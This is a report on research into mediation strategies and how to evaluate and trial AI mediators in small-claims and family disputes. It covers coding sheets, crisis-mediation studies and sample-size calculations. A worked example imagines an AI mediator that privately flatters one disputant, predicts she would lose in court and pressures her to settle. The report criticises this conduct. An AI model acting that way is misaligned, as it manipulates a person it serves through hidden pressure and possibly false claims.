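The custody study also identified a fourth strategy, *directing*. Directing mediators set and enforced rules, explained one parent to the other and argued for one parent's ideas. Parents were less likely to say that these mediators had listened to or respected them. These parents were also more likely to return to court with an adversarial motion, and they filed more such motions. The Judiciary's summary gives the follow-up period as twelve months, while Wissler gives it as six. As with caucusing, this may be because quarrelsome parents both need more rules and file more motions.

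The more time parents spent in caucuses (private meetings with the mediator), the more likely they were to say that the mediator respected them and didn't take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe they could work with the other parent. So caucusing improved the mediator's ratings while harming the parents' outlook on working together, at least in the short run. The harm no longer showed after six months, and caucusing had no effect on agreements or later motions.

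An AI mediator that talks to each parent separately could easily produce the same combination, and a developer who saw only the ratings would be pleased with it.

### Meeting each side before the mediation

Private meetings seem to help more when they come first, provided the mediator uses them to build trust. In *Caucus with Care*, Swaab and Brett (2007) found that early trust-building meetings were associated with more settlements and less personal conflict afterwards. Mediators who used early meetings to get each side to accept a proposal had no more settlements overall, and conflict over the disputants' goals increased. In a later study of employment disputes by Swaab, trust-building meetings again had good results, while early proposals were associated with fewer settlements and more conflict, both personal and over goals.

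The mediators in these studies decided for themselves when to hold the meetings, so the studies are not experiments, though they are sometimes treated as such. *Caucus with Care* analysed 1,381 labour and family mediations in the Netherlands. Mediators were less likely to hold an early meeting in family cases with a lot of personal conflict, so some of the apparent benefit could come from easier cases. The researchers adjusted for the initial level of conflict, but the mediators themselves rated the conflict both before and after, and a mediator who has spent time building trust may be inclined to see less conflict at the end.

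The advice against early proposals doesn't apply to every kind of dispute either. Early proposals were associated with fewer settlements and more conflict in labour disputes, but with more settlements and less conflict in family disputes.

The nearest AI equivalent is the preparation assistant that Bergen and Kraus built, which first builds rapport and then discusses trade-offs in the same conversation. The Dutch results are a reason to record how much of the conversation it spends on each, and to check whether the user ends up understanding the dispute better or more firmly attached to one deal.

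### A coding sheet for AI transcripts

The sheet below combines the Maryland codes with the task force's category of pressing, which was not one of the 16 behaviours in the small-claims analysis. The last column lists what an evaluator would expect based on studies of human mediators.

| Code | Count a statement if the mediator | Example | Evidence from human mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | Asks for the disputants' solutions, sums those up, or asks how they would work | "When could you redo the joint?" | More agreements; fewer enforcement actions in small claims |
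| Reflecting | States back an emotion or interest that a disputant expressed | "You felt furious when the leak came back." | Gains on the day; lasting gains in custody cases only |
| Suggesting by question | Asks about an idea that neither disputant raised | "Would a written guarantee help?" | Very little |
| Offering | Gives an opinion, promotes its own solution or predicts a verdict | "$900 is steep for an hour's work." | Poorer views of the outcome months later |
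| Taking a side | Supports, praises or criticises one disputant | "You have been very reasonable." | Part of directing in custody cases |
| Directing | Sets rules or explains one disputant to the other | "Please discuss only the price for now." | More adversarial motions in custody cases |
| Pressing | Urges a concession or warns of the cost of not settling | "You'll both regret leaving without a deal." | Mixed for settlement, mostly bad for disputants' views |
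| Asking about facts | Asks what happened | "Did you test the joint before you left?" | Lowers the eliciting score; no separate finding |

The evaluator should break each message into single statements before coding it. In Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute, an AI mediator's message fitted 3.1 categories on average, compared with 1.1 for a human mediator's. Assigning only one code per message would therefore miss most of what the AI did.

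Some of Maryland's rules settle cases on which coders would otherwise disagree. A prediction about the court counts as legal assessment even if it also supports one side. Praise for one disputant counts as support, but praise for both counts as the mediator's opinion. "It sounds like you feel that she shouldn't have done that" isn't a reflection of emotion, because it names no emotion. "Concerned" doesn't count as an emotion, so many chatbot sentences won't qualify as reflections of emotion.

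The Maryland observers coded what mediators did but not how well they did it. A clumsy or mistaken guess at someone's feelings counted the same as a perceptive one. That matters more with AI, because a language model can easily put a sympathetic paraphrase at the top of every message. The evaluator should also note whether the disputant confirmed the paraphrase, corrected it or ignored it.

Four other things need a note for each session:

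- The share of the mediator's statements that only one side could see, with trust-building and proposals counted separately.
- Who first suggested each term of the final agreement.
- Any issue that a disputant raised and the mediator never returned to.
- Whether the mediator told the two sides incompatible things in private, such as telling each that the judge would probably favour the other.

Coding from transcripts can improve on live observation because coders don't have to see the ending. The Maryland observers watched each session to the end, so they knew who had settled. If transcript coders stop just before either side first accepts the terms, summaries of the finished agreement can't inflate the eliciting score.

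Two coders can also compare their work statement by statement. The Maryland check compared shares, and two coders can both label 20% of statements as eliciting but choose different ones.

A language model can do most of the coding, as it did for Hale and Gratch, but somebody has to compare its results with human coding separately for each code. Hale and Gratch compared the model's emotion scores with human ratings but reported no similar check for the codes they applied to the mediators' messages.

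### One exchange, coded

Suppose an AI mediator is handling the plumber's dispute in a chat. Its first message goes to both people and contains three statements. The plumber replies that he would redo the joint, and when the mediator asks him for a date, he says Friday. The mediator then writes privately to the homeowner, who answers that she supposes she could pay $600. Finally, the mediator proposes the terms to both of them in one last message.

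| Mediator's statement | Seen by | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "It sounds as if you were upset when the leak came back." | Both | Reflecting |
| "What would put this right for each of you?" | Both | Eliciting |
| "Would you consider a free repair and a lower bill?" | Both | Suggesting by question |
| "When could you come back?" | Both | Eliciting |
| "Thank you for being so patient and reasonable." | Homeowner | Taking a side |
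| "A judge would probably make you pay most of the $900." | Homeowner | Offering |
| "Would you pay $600?" | Homeowner | Suggesting by question |
| "Otherwise you will lose a day's wages at court." | Homeowner | Pressing |
| "So he redoes the joint by Friday, and you pay $600." | Both | Eliciting |
| "Does that work for you both?" | Both | Eliciting |

Four of the ten statements are eliciting. In the Maryland sessions, the three kinds of statement that raise the eliciting score made up about a quarter of the total, so this mediator looks better than average.

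The details reflect less well on the mediator. It asked what would put things right but made its own suggestion in the same message. Its closing summary counted as eliciting, although the $600 was the mediator's own figure. If the evaluator discounts those two statements, the eliciting share falls to 20%. Of the three main terms, the mediator supplied the repair and the price, and the plumber supplied only the day.

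The problem is the private message, which the plumber can't see. In it, the mediator praises the homeowner, predicts that she will lose, names a price and warns her about her wages. She may not describe any of this as pressure if somebody asks her that evening, because it came with a compliment. Counting the codes won't show whether the prediction was right, so a lawyer should check it. If the homeowner had a good defence, a wrong prediction may have cost her several hundred dollars.

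An evaluator also shouldn't turn the sheet into a single score, because nobody has shown how many eliciting statements offset one threat. A developer who trained a system to raise its share of eliciting statements could end up with one that constantly asks for people's ideas and ignores the answers. The sheet is more useful for choosing which transcripts to read in full and for comparing two versions of the same mediator on similar disputes.

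### Whether the findings carry over to AI

All 47 studies in the task force's review took place in person, and none involved an AI mediator. The case that their results will transfer is strongest for eliciting the parties' own suggestions, because the reasons to expect it to work don't depend on whether a person or a machine asks. The homeowner knows when she gets paid and the plumber knows which days he is free, so a deal made from their suggestions is more likely to suit facts that the mediator never learns. People may also feel more bound by terms they proposed themselves.

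Pressure from an AI mediator might work as well as pressure from a human, as flattery did in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But people might find an AI's pressure easier to ignore, since closing a chat window takes less nerve than walking out on a human mediator.

Other findings are more likely to depend on having a human mediator in the room. In the Maryland small-claims study, disputants felt that they and the other side had understood each other better when at least one mediator was of their own race. A text-based AI can't reproduce that effect in the same way, whatever caused it. People may also value being heard by someone the court sent, and may give less credit to an AI's sympathetic sentences, especially after reading several of them.

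Hale and Gratch's AI suggested trade-offs far more often than the untrained human mediators did, and they think such systems may naturally tend towards *evaluative* mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions. The AI often offered two packages and asked whether both sides would consider either. Under the Maryland rules, these questions would count as suggestions by question, which made up only 1% to 2% of human mediators' coded statements there and contributed little to any of the three strategies.

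The Maryland study therefore barely tested the most characteristic habit of an AI mediator. The study's poor results for offering opinions don't automatically apply to this habit, and ending in a question mark isn't enough to make it eliciting.

An AI's suggestions may also be better than a human's, at least when the AI knows what each side cares about most, as it did in the jersey dispute. An AI that proposes packages before asking about those priorities has to guess them.

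Caucusing is the least certain case. Many AI systems take each person's messages privately throughout, which resembles a permanent caucus. The Habermas Machine collects opinions this way, although everyone then reads the same draft statement. In Maryland, caucuses took up 8% of the average session and never more than 71%. Extrapolating the estimate from the court records would imply that going from no caucusing to caucusing for the whole session multiplies the odds of an enforcement action by about 330. That figure is absurdly large, so the statistical model can't be extrapolated to mediation that is private throughout.

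Private AI chats may do less harm than human caucuses because nobody waits in a corridor wondering what the other side is saying, and switching to a private channel doesn't signal that the talks are in trouble. Welton, Pruitt and McGuillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, set out the theoretical advantages of meeting people alone. The parties should be less defensive and readier to offer solutions, and the mediator can build rapport without worrying about appearing to favour one side.

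The same article warned that people would also be more willing to attack someone who isn't there. A later study by Welton and others, which Wissler summarises, found that disputants did express more hostility in caucuses than in joint sessions. A chatbot that responds with sympathy could encourage this. If the two sides never talk directly, the homeowner can't hear the plumber apologise, and neither gets practice at dealing with the other. This matters a great deal for parents who have ten more years of school holidays to arrange, but little in a dispute over a one-off repair bill.

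England's telephone mediation service is a useful human comparison, because its mediators also speak to each side separately throughout. If a follow-up study found that people kept its settlements as often as agreements made face to face, private AI mediation would look much less risky. Until then, evaluators should treat a high share of private messages in a dispute as a reason to follow it up first.

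## Agreements reached under outside pressure

A powerful state that mediates a war can press much harder than a mediator in a courthouse. It can promise aid to a government that signs and threaten sanctions or air strikes against one that refuses. Researchers can also tell whether these agreements lasted, because a return to war is easy to observe. International crises are therefore good cases for testing whether a mediator's pressure can produce an agreement now but make it less likely to last.

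### Three styles of mediating a crisis

Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared three styles of mediation using the International Crisis Behavior project's records of crises between 1918 and 2001. They looked at whether the two sides signed a formal agreement, whether the mediation helped end the crisis, and whether tension fell afterwards. The project counts tension as reduced if the same adversaries had no further crisis within five years, so this outcome is a rough measure of durability.

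The definitions and results in the table come from a summary by Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*.

| Style | What the mediator does | Effect on reaching agreement and ending the crisis | Effect on later tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Keeps the two sides talking and sharing information | Smallest | Largest reduction |
| Formulation | Proposes a solution or argues for one already on the table | In between | No reduction |
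| Manipulation | Uses rewards and threats to steer both sides towards the outcome it favours | Largest | Smaller reduction than facilitation |

Facilitation ranks last if mediation styles are judged by the number of agreements reached, but first if they are judged by which leaves the lowest tension afterwards. Formulation should interest developers of AI mediators because Hale and Gratch's AI did something similar when it kept offering the disputants packages. In international crises, formulation helped to produce agreements but did not improve relations afterwards.

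Nobody assigned these styles at random, however. Mediators often use all three in the same crisis, and some probably turn to threats only after talking has failed. Facilitation may look good partly because mediators use it when the adversaries are already willing to talk. Druckman and Waters suggest using manipulation to stop the immediate crisis and facilitation to build goodwill. That is a reasonable inference from the averages, but the averages don't show that crises with both styles ended best.

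A review for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA, 2017) reports that coercive mediation produces agreements and reduces violence faster, though some studies find that the peace is less durable. Gentler mediation appears to produce longer-lasting agreements and more satisfied parties.

### What happens when the inducements end

In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) suggests why a mediator's agreements might break down later. In an invented example, two countries are fighting over an oilfield that earns $100 million a year.

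1. Country A expects that fighting on would eventually leave it with the equivalent of $65 million a year, after the costs of the war. Country B expects $45 million. Together they want $110 million, so no division of the oil money satisfies both.
2. A mediator offers each country $10 million a year in aid if they sign. With a 60–40 split of the oil money, A now gets $70 million and B gets $50 million. Both do better than they expect to do by fighting, so they sign.
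3. Three years later, the mediator's government loses interest and the aid stops.
4. A is left with $60 million and B with $40 million. Each again expects to do better by fighting.

Both countries may have signed in good faith. The aid was what Beardsley calls an artificial incentive, and the agreement was worth keeping only while the aid lasted. The countries' demands can also change. If A buys new aircraft and now expects $75 million from a war, it will want to break the agreement even if the aid continues.

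Beardsley claims that such an agreement can be less durable than one the two sides would have reached without a mediator. Left alone, A and B would probably have fought until at least one lowered its expectations, and the terms would then have matched what each thought it could get. But many people might have died in the meantime, so a three-year peace may still be better than a more durable one that starts three years later.

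Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, also stress the terms of the agreement. Ceasefires often come with monitors, or with penalties for whoever attacks first, but they argue that these may not be enough if one side believes another war would get it a better deal. They found that ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires were more likely to last when one side had consistently won the battles. In the oilfield example, a clear run of victories for A might lower B's expectations to $30 million. The two countries would then want $95 million between them, and could agree without any aid.

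Pressure can also bring people into talks when they have no intention of settling. The political scientist Eric Min collected daily data on battles and negotiations in 92 wars between states, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Ukraine and Elsewhere, Is Third-Party Diplomacy Helpful in Ending Wars?* (2025). Min found that talks held under outside pressure were likely to fail, and that the warring sides could exploit them. In 1948, for example, the United Nations called for a temporary ceasefire so that its mediator, Folke Bernadotte, could negotiate between Israel and the Arab states. The ceasefire began that June, but both sides used it to rearm, so counting ceasefires would have been a misleading way to measure the mediation's success.

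Some kinds of pressure have a better record. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) compares ceasefires reached under pressure between 1914 and 2001 with the most similar ones reached without it. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but only the most crippling kinds also make another war too damaging to fight. If that is right, pressure that takes little effort to apply, such as an AI mediator's warnings, is the most likely to produce an agreement that doesn't last.

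### Harder conflicts to begin with

Gartner and Bercovitch (2006), in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, give a different reason why mediated agreements might look fragile. They argue that mediators get the tough cases, which tend to produce short-lived settlements whoever handles them. But mediation also helps resolve the underlying issues, which makes a settlement more likely to last. The first effect can hide the second, as these invented figures show.

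| | Agreements in easy conflicts | Of those, lasted | Agreements in hard conflicts | Of those, lasted | All agreements that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 6 (30%) | 70 of 100 |
| Mediator | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 50 of 100 |

The mediators improve the chance of a lasting agreement by ten percentage points in both kinds of conflict. Their agreements still look worse overall, at 50% compared with 70%, because four-fifths of them come from hard conflicts. The same selection effect makes court mediation look bad when judges refer only the cases nobody else could settle.

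In *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration*, Gartner reports that a standard analysis finds no link between directive mediation and how long settlements last. Gartner calls this result misleading, because directive mediators take on conflicts whose settlements are less likely to last, while their methods make those settlements more durable. If Gartner is right, directive mediation helps settlements last, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure produces agreements but makes them less durable.

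The argument depends on separating the effect of the mediator from the difficulty of the conflict. This is hard because a government may send its best diplomats in response to intelligence reports that are not in any dataset.

Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, also accounted for selection by analysing which crises get a mediator as well as how they end, but found a different pattern. Mediation was more likely when the problems were manageable enough that it would probably succeed, or when one side had "devious" reasons for accepting it, such as playing for time. The Camp David talks of 1978 are an example of the first kind. By then, Israel and Egypt had fought five wars, and President Sadat of Egypt had already made a risky visit to Jerusalem. Both sides were readier for peace than before, so it is easy to give President Carter's mediation too much credit. In the Democratic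 Republic of Congo, by contrast, successive mediators failed between 1998 and 2002. That conflict involved seven states and several rebel groups, so the failures are weak evidence about how good the mediators were.

The two accounts may be compatible. Beardsley found that, among crises that got a mediator, the parties with less manageable problems preferred the mediators with the most potential to be effective. Powerful mediators could therefore face harder cases than weak mediators do, even if mediated crises tend to be easier overall. After accounting for selection, he found that mediation worked, and that it worked best when well-resourced mediators were willing to use every tactic they had. He therefore isn't arguing against pressure when he warns that inducements fade over the long term.

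The timing of failures can help show which explanation is right. If mediators get harder conflicts, their agreements should be at greater risk from the start. If the cause is fading inducements, the agreements should hold well at first and become more likely to fail as the mediator's influence declines.

Weak agreements tend to fail early without outside support, so those that survive are mostly strong. If a mediator keeps weak agreements in place for two years, more will fail in the third, even if the agreements are no worse than they would have been otherwise. A higher rate of later failures is therefore not conclusive evidence that the mediator produced worse agreements.

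### The argument since 2020

In *Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021), the political scientists Ruhe and Volg reanalysed the published evidence that manipulative mediation causes long-term problems, and used the timing of failures to challenge Beardsley's conclusion. They disagree with Beardsley partly about which of two measures to look at. The *hazard rate* is the risk that an agreement which has lasted so far will fail in the coming year. The *survival function* is the share of the original agreements still in force. The invented figures below follow 100 agreements of each kind.

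| Year | Fail this year, no mediator | Fail this year, heavy pressure | Still in force, no mediator | Still in force, heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 80 | 95 |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 72 | 86 |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 65 | 73 |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | 58 | 62 |
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 52 | 53 |
| 6 | 10% | 15% | 47 | 45 |

From the third year on, agreements reached under pressure fail at a higher rate than other agreements, as Beardsley's theory predicts. But more of them are still in force until the end of the fifth year, because so few failed in the first year. Someone looking only at the hazard rates could conclude that pressure had backfired after three years.

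Ruhe and Volg found that manipulative mediation, in which the mediator uses rewards or threats, was associated with substantially more stability than no mediation. The advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without rewards or threats had no apparent relationship with stability.

In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepts that survival functions make the trade-off clearer and that lighter mediation does less for stability than the original analysis suggested. But Beardsley maintains that testing the theory requires looking at changes in the hazard rate, and that almost all of the theory's original implications are still supported.

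The share of agreements still in force is the better guide to whether a mediator is worth using, while changes in the yearly risk of failure help an evaluator explain why its agreements fail. Ruhe and Volg's reanalysis weakens the case that gentle mediation produces lasting peace. In wars and crises, heavy pressure probably delays renewed conflict, but it is much less clear that it leaves the parties with a worse agreement than they would have had without it. In a review of research on peace agreements, the economist Dominic Rohner concludes that it has been difficult to establish any causal effect of mediation.

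### Supports that end with the session

Evaluators can test the idea of fading inducements on much smaller disputes by asking why each side agreed and whether that reason will still hold when payment is due. Suppose the homeowner agrees to pay $600 because the AI mediator tells her that a judge would probably make her pay most of the $900. The next day, a lawyer friend tells her that she would probably have had to pay only $400. She no longer has her reason for signing, and the first instalment is still a week away. If she had agreed because another plumber quoted her $600 for the same job, she would still have that reason after talking to her friend.

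| What the agreement may depend on | When it ends | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline, such as an offer that closes at 5 p.m. | When the deadline passes | Whether agreements signed in the last few minutes fail more often than earlier ones |
| The mediator's presence | When the chat closes | Whether both sides still want the deal the next day, before the mediator contacts them again |
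| The mediator's persuasive skill | Within hours or days | Whether each side can explain, in their own words, why the deal is better than going to court |
| Reminders and help after signing | When the operator stops providing them | Whether missed payments rise soon afterwards |

These checks are imperfect because people who sign at the last minute may have the hardest disputes, which is again Gartner and Bercovitch's point. Recording the date of every missed payment helps, because missed payments that cluster just after the reminders stop are harder to attribute to difficult disputes than a high rate of missed payments throughout.

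An agreement that depends on outside support can still be good if the support lasts as long as the obligations. American aid to Israel and Egypt continued for decades after Camp David, and the peace lasted too. A homeowner with two instalments to pay needs reminders for only a couple of months. Two parents who can agree on school holidays only when an AI mediator words their messages may need the mediator for ten years, and they should know that before the operator closes the service or starts charging for it.

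Human mediators rarely stay that long. The HD Centre's *It ain’t over ’til it’s over*, which considers a role for mediation after an agreement, notes that many people criticise mediators for leaving once they have a deal. An AI mediator could stay available cheaply, but it might change during that time. Mehrl and Böhmelt (2020), in *How mediator leadership transitions influence mediation effectiveness*, argue that a new government in the mediating country can undermine the flow of trustworthy information on which mediation depends. Replacing the language model halfway through a payment plan might cause a similar problem if the new model handles a missed instalment differently from how the old one said it would.

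A study of civil wars is more encouraging for AI mediators, which have no money or troops to offer. The study, summarised in Peace Science Digest, distinguished material leverage from credibility, which comes from a mediator's information, knowledge of the conflict and perceived commitment to the peace process. Material leverage helped to secure agreements in the short term, but credibility did more for durable peace. An AI mediator can give both sides accurate information about their dispute, although it may find it harder to convince them that it is committed to the process.

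### How small disputes differ from wars

The biggest difference is that courts can often make a homeowner pay what she agreed to but can't make a country keep a peace agreement. She may stop wanting the deal and still pay every instalment because she fears an order against her wages. When the inducement to agree fades, the result might be late payment, resentment or an enforcement action rather than the collapse of the agreement. Studies of ceasefires are a better guide to informal promises between neighbours or housemates, which nobody is likely to enforce.

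These studies also don't show that the effect of persuasion wears off. The inducements in Beardsley's theory come from an outside power with its own influence over the combatants. An AI mediator influences people mostly through words, and people sometimes stay persuaded for years. The comparison gives evaluators a reason to ask whether the effect of persuasion fades, but they will need their own follow-ups to find out.

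How long an agreement has to last also matters, because the parties' positions can change in that time. An army can grow stronger during a ceasefire, but the plumber's legal claim is unlikely to grow much stronger in the month before a final instalment. Parenting arrangements are more like ceasefires, because the parents' incomes, homes and partners can change over the years.

The case for pressure is also weaker in small disputes. A ceasefire may save thousands of lives even if it fails after three years. If a payment plan fails after one instalment, the plumber has gained $300 but still has to chase the rest, and will perhaps wait months longer for a trial than if the two of them had returned to the courtroom that afternoon.

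## Designing a trial of an AI mediator

A court could find out how well an AI mediator's agreements last by randomly assigning real disputes to it and checking a year later which disputes are over. The published experiments fall well short of this. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a seller who walked away lost only the chance of a $3 bonus, and Bergen and Kraus stopped measuring as soon as the conversation ended. The steps below are for a court like the plumber's, which hears many small claims and already has some human mediators.

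### Choose one main outcome

The court should judge the AI mediator mainly by the share of all referred disputes that are resolved twelve months after referral. A dispute counts as resolved if it has ended, both sides have done everything due by then (or freely agreed to change what was due), and neither has gone back to court about it. Fixing this measure before the trial starts stops the operator from trying many measures and advertising the one with the most favorable result.

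A court judgment can resolve a dispute, just as an agreement can. A plumber who wins $700 in court and receives it, for example, has a resolved dispute. In the Maryland comparison by the Administrative Office of the Courts, 69% of the cases without a mediator ended in a verdict and only 16% in an agreement. If a study counted only agreements, almost any mediator would look better than none.

Withdrawn claims need more care, because a plaintiff may drop a claim after getting the money or after giving up. The court should count a withdrawal as resolved only if there is a record of payment or the plaintiff confirms the matter is over. Otherwise a mediator could score well by wearing plaintiffs down.

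The twelve months should run from the referral, since disputes that never settle have no signing date. Twelve months is long enough in Maryland, where people who don't settle normally get their trial the same day. In England, small claims have taken about a year to reach a hearing, so much of the group without a mediator would still be waiting after twelve months. A court with delays this long should choose a later date, such as 24 months, and report separately how quickly disputes ended.

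The court should record endorsement at the end of the session as a secondary measure. It can help explain the later results, but it shouldn't be used to decide which mediator did better.

### Choose the comparisons

A full trial would have four groups of disputes: one with the AI mediator, one with no mediator, one with a trained human mediator, and one with the AI and a human reviewer.

The group without a mediator shows whether the AI adds anything, since many disputes end without help. Judges may dislike withholding mediation, but some have allowed it. Resolution Systems Institute describes Wissler's research on mediation in nine Ohio courts, which compared cases randomly assigned to mediation or no mediation.

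The human mediators in the trial should be trained. Hale and Gratch say that using AI mediators in high-stakes professional settings would require comparing them with trained mediators, which their own study couldn't do because it used crowdworkers. The court should let its mediators work as they usually do, even if they meet people in person while the AI uses a chat window. The trial then can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the chat, but it compares the two services the court can offer.

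A cautious court would probably start by having a person review the AI's messages before the parties see them. Tessler and colleagues suggest something similar for deliberation, with a human facilitator editing the AI's draft statements before the group sees them. The evaluator should record how often reviewers change a message and how long they spend on each one, because a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds adds cost without protecting anyone.

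A court with too few disputes for four groups should drop some groups rather than make them all smaller. The comparison with no mediator matters most if the court has no mediators now, while the comparison with trained humans matters most if the AI might replace a good human service.

### Ask for consent, then assign whole disputes

The court should ask both sides to join the trial before anyone knows which group they will be in. In Maryland, people had already agreed to mediate when the researchers asked them to take part, while people in the comparison group knew they were getting only questionnaires. In Baltimore, the comparison group refused more often, mostly because people worried about delay, and the researchers offered them a $10 gift card. Uneven refusals like these can make the two groups differ before mediation starts.

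Once both sides have agreed to take part, a computer should randomly assign the dispute as a whole, because the two sides share a mediator and an outcome. It should randomize separately for each courthouse and type of claim. In a Baltimore study, claims against tenants who had stayed on after their lease ended made up 22% of the comparison group but only 12% of the mediated group. Randomizing within each type of claim would have kept those shares close.

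Some landlords and debt collectors will appear in dozens of cases. They may learn how the AI works and use that knowledge in later cases, so the evaluator should identify them and check whether the results change when their cases are excluded.

### Count every dispute in the group it was assigned to

Some people assigned to the AI mediator will refuse to use it or close the chat after two messages. Their disputes should still be counted in the AI group when the results are analysed. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (Herbert, Kasza and Bø, 2018) shows why with a hypothetical trial of exercise for knee pain. If depressed people are less likely to do the exercises and also report more pain, then leaving out everyone who didn't exercise makes exercise look better than it is. In mediation, the people who close the chat are probably those least willing to compromise, so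 leaving out their disputes would probably make the AI mediator look better than it is.

Comparing only the disputes that settled to see whose agreements last longer is just as misleading. Suppose each group contains 100 disputes of three kinds, and 40% of judgments hold.

| Kind of dispute | Number | Holding after a year, no mediator | Holding after a year, AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles with or without the AI | 40 | 36 of 40 agreements | 38 of 40 agreements |
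| Settles only with the AI | 30 | 12 of 30 judgments | 18 of 30 agreements |
| Goes to trial either way | 30 | 12 of 30 judgments | 12 of 30 judgments |
| **All disputes** | 100 | **60%** | **68%** |
| **Settled disputes only** | | **90%** (36 of 40) | **80%** (56 of 70) |

The AI does at least as well with every kind of dispute, and eight more disputes per 100 end permanently. But a smaller share of its agreements lasts, because it also settles difficult disputes that would otherwise have gone to trial.

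The same comparison can make a bad mediator look good. Suppose a second AI settles only the 25 easiest disputes in the top row, and 24 of those agreements hold, a rate of 96%. The 15 disputes it does not settle go to trial, where only six of the judgments hold, so the total number of agreements and judgments that hold falls to 54.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients die. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* gives the example of a trial that measures quality of life after a year, which is undefined for anyone who has died by then. Durability is likewise undefined when the parties reach no agreement. *The estimands framework* describes one solution, which is to compare only the patients who would have survived under either treatment. The equivalent here is the top row of the table, where the AI raises durability from 90% to 95%.

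In a real trial, the evaluator can't tell which row a dispute belongs in, only that the AI produced 70 agreements and 14 of them broke. If the AI never prevents a settlement that would have happened anyway, about 40 of the 70 belong in the top row, the disputes that would have settled without it. All 14 broken agreements might be among those 40, or none might, so between 65% and 100% of the top-row agreements lasted. Of the agreements reached without a mediator, 90% lasted. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the AI made the top-row agreements stronger or weaker, but can still tell whether more disputes ended for good with the AI than without a mediator.

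The operator may also want to know how much the AI helps the people who use it. Herbert and colleagues give a simple estimate, which divides the difference in outcomes between the whole groups by the difference in the share who received the treatment. If 60% of the AI group used the mediator and nobody in the other group could, an eight-point difference becomes 8 ÷ 0.6, or about 13 points. This assumes that assignment to the AI didn't affect people who never used it, which is doubtful in mediation because some people settle early to avoid the session.

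### Work out how many disputes the trial needs

A trial has 80% *power* if it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of disputes needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected rates, and p̄ is their average. With Maryland's rates of return to court, 42% and 21%, p̄ is 0.315. The two terms in the square brackets come to 1.288 and 0.538, and the square of their sum is 3.33. Dividing by 0.21² gives 75.5, so the trial needs 76 disputes per group.

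A court should ignore that small number, because the 21% leaves out failed mediations. Counting them could raise the figure to about 31%. The difference would shrink further if 40% of the people offered an AI mediator turned it down.

| Difference to detect | Rates | Disputes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to court, full agreements against everything else | 42% and 21% | 76 |
| Returns to court, a smaller difference | 30% and 21% | 367 |
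| Returns to court, including failed mediations | 42% and 31% | 300 |
| The same, if 40% refuse the AI mediator | 42% and 35.4% | About 850 |
| Disputes resolved and holding, as in the invented trial | 60% and 68% | 564 |

The last row is the best guide for the main outcome. Allowing for a few lost records, the court needs about 610 disputes in each group, or 1,220 in total, for a simple comparison of the AI with no mediator. It needs many more filings because people often don't come to court. In Montgomery County, both sides turned up in only about half of the cases the researchers had picked for comparison.

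If the court instead wants to show that a cheaper AI is nearly as good as its human mediators, it first has to decide how many lasting resolutions it would give up for the savings. If the true rate of lasting resolution is 68% for both, the trial needs about 340 disputes per group to rule out a shortfall of ten percentage points, and about 1,370 per group to rule out a shortfall of five. Finding "no significant difference" between the AI and human mediators in a trial of 50 disputes would not rule out either shortfall.

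The sample size for questionnaires also needs adjusting, because two people in the same dispute tend to give related answers. If each dispute involves m people whose answers have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 people from 100 two-person disputes provide about as much information as 133 unrelated people.

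### Follow up at three and twelve months

| When | From records | From the disputants |
|---|---|---|
| End of the session | How it ended, the terms, the AI's version | Endorsement, and whether they felt heard, pushed or unable to refuse |
| Three months | Payments due and made, filings in court | Whether the other side has kept its word, and any new problem |
| Twelve months | The same, plus new cases between the same people | Whether the dispute is over, and whether they would decide the same way again |

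Each follow-up needs a fixed window, such as 11 to 15 weeks for the three-month interview, because a homeowner who is still paying on time in week 9 may have defaulted by week 40. In Maryland, the follow-up calls came from 2.1 to 11.4 months after the court date.

The trial should measure its main outcome from records wherever possible. The Maryland researchers had court records a year later for 183 of their 197 cases, or 93%. Court files miss many broken promises, so during the trial the court should also ask everyone in every group to pay through its office.

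Surveys rarely do as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems and skilled humans could change people's political opinions. Five to ten months later, they resurveyed 2,782 of the 4,055 participants (69%). They checked that people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and that the results held under different assumptions about who was missing.

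A court can do a cruder version of that check. Suppose that, among disputes with a known outcome, 68% of those with the AI are holding and 60% of those without a mediator are. If the outcome is missing for 7% of each group, the true difference could be anything from 0.4 to 14 points in the AI's favour. If it is missing for 31%, the difference could be anything from 25 points against the AI to 37 points in its favour. These extremes are very unlikely, but a trial that relies on interviews would be hard to defend against a critic who thinks the missing debtors are the ones who didn't pay.

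### Protect the disputants while the trial runs

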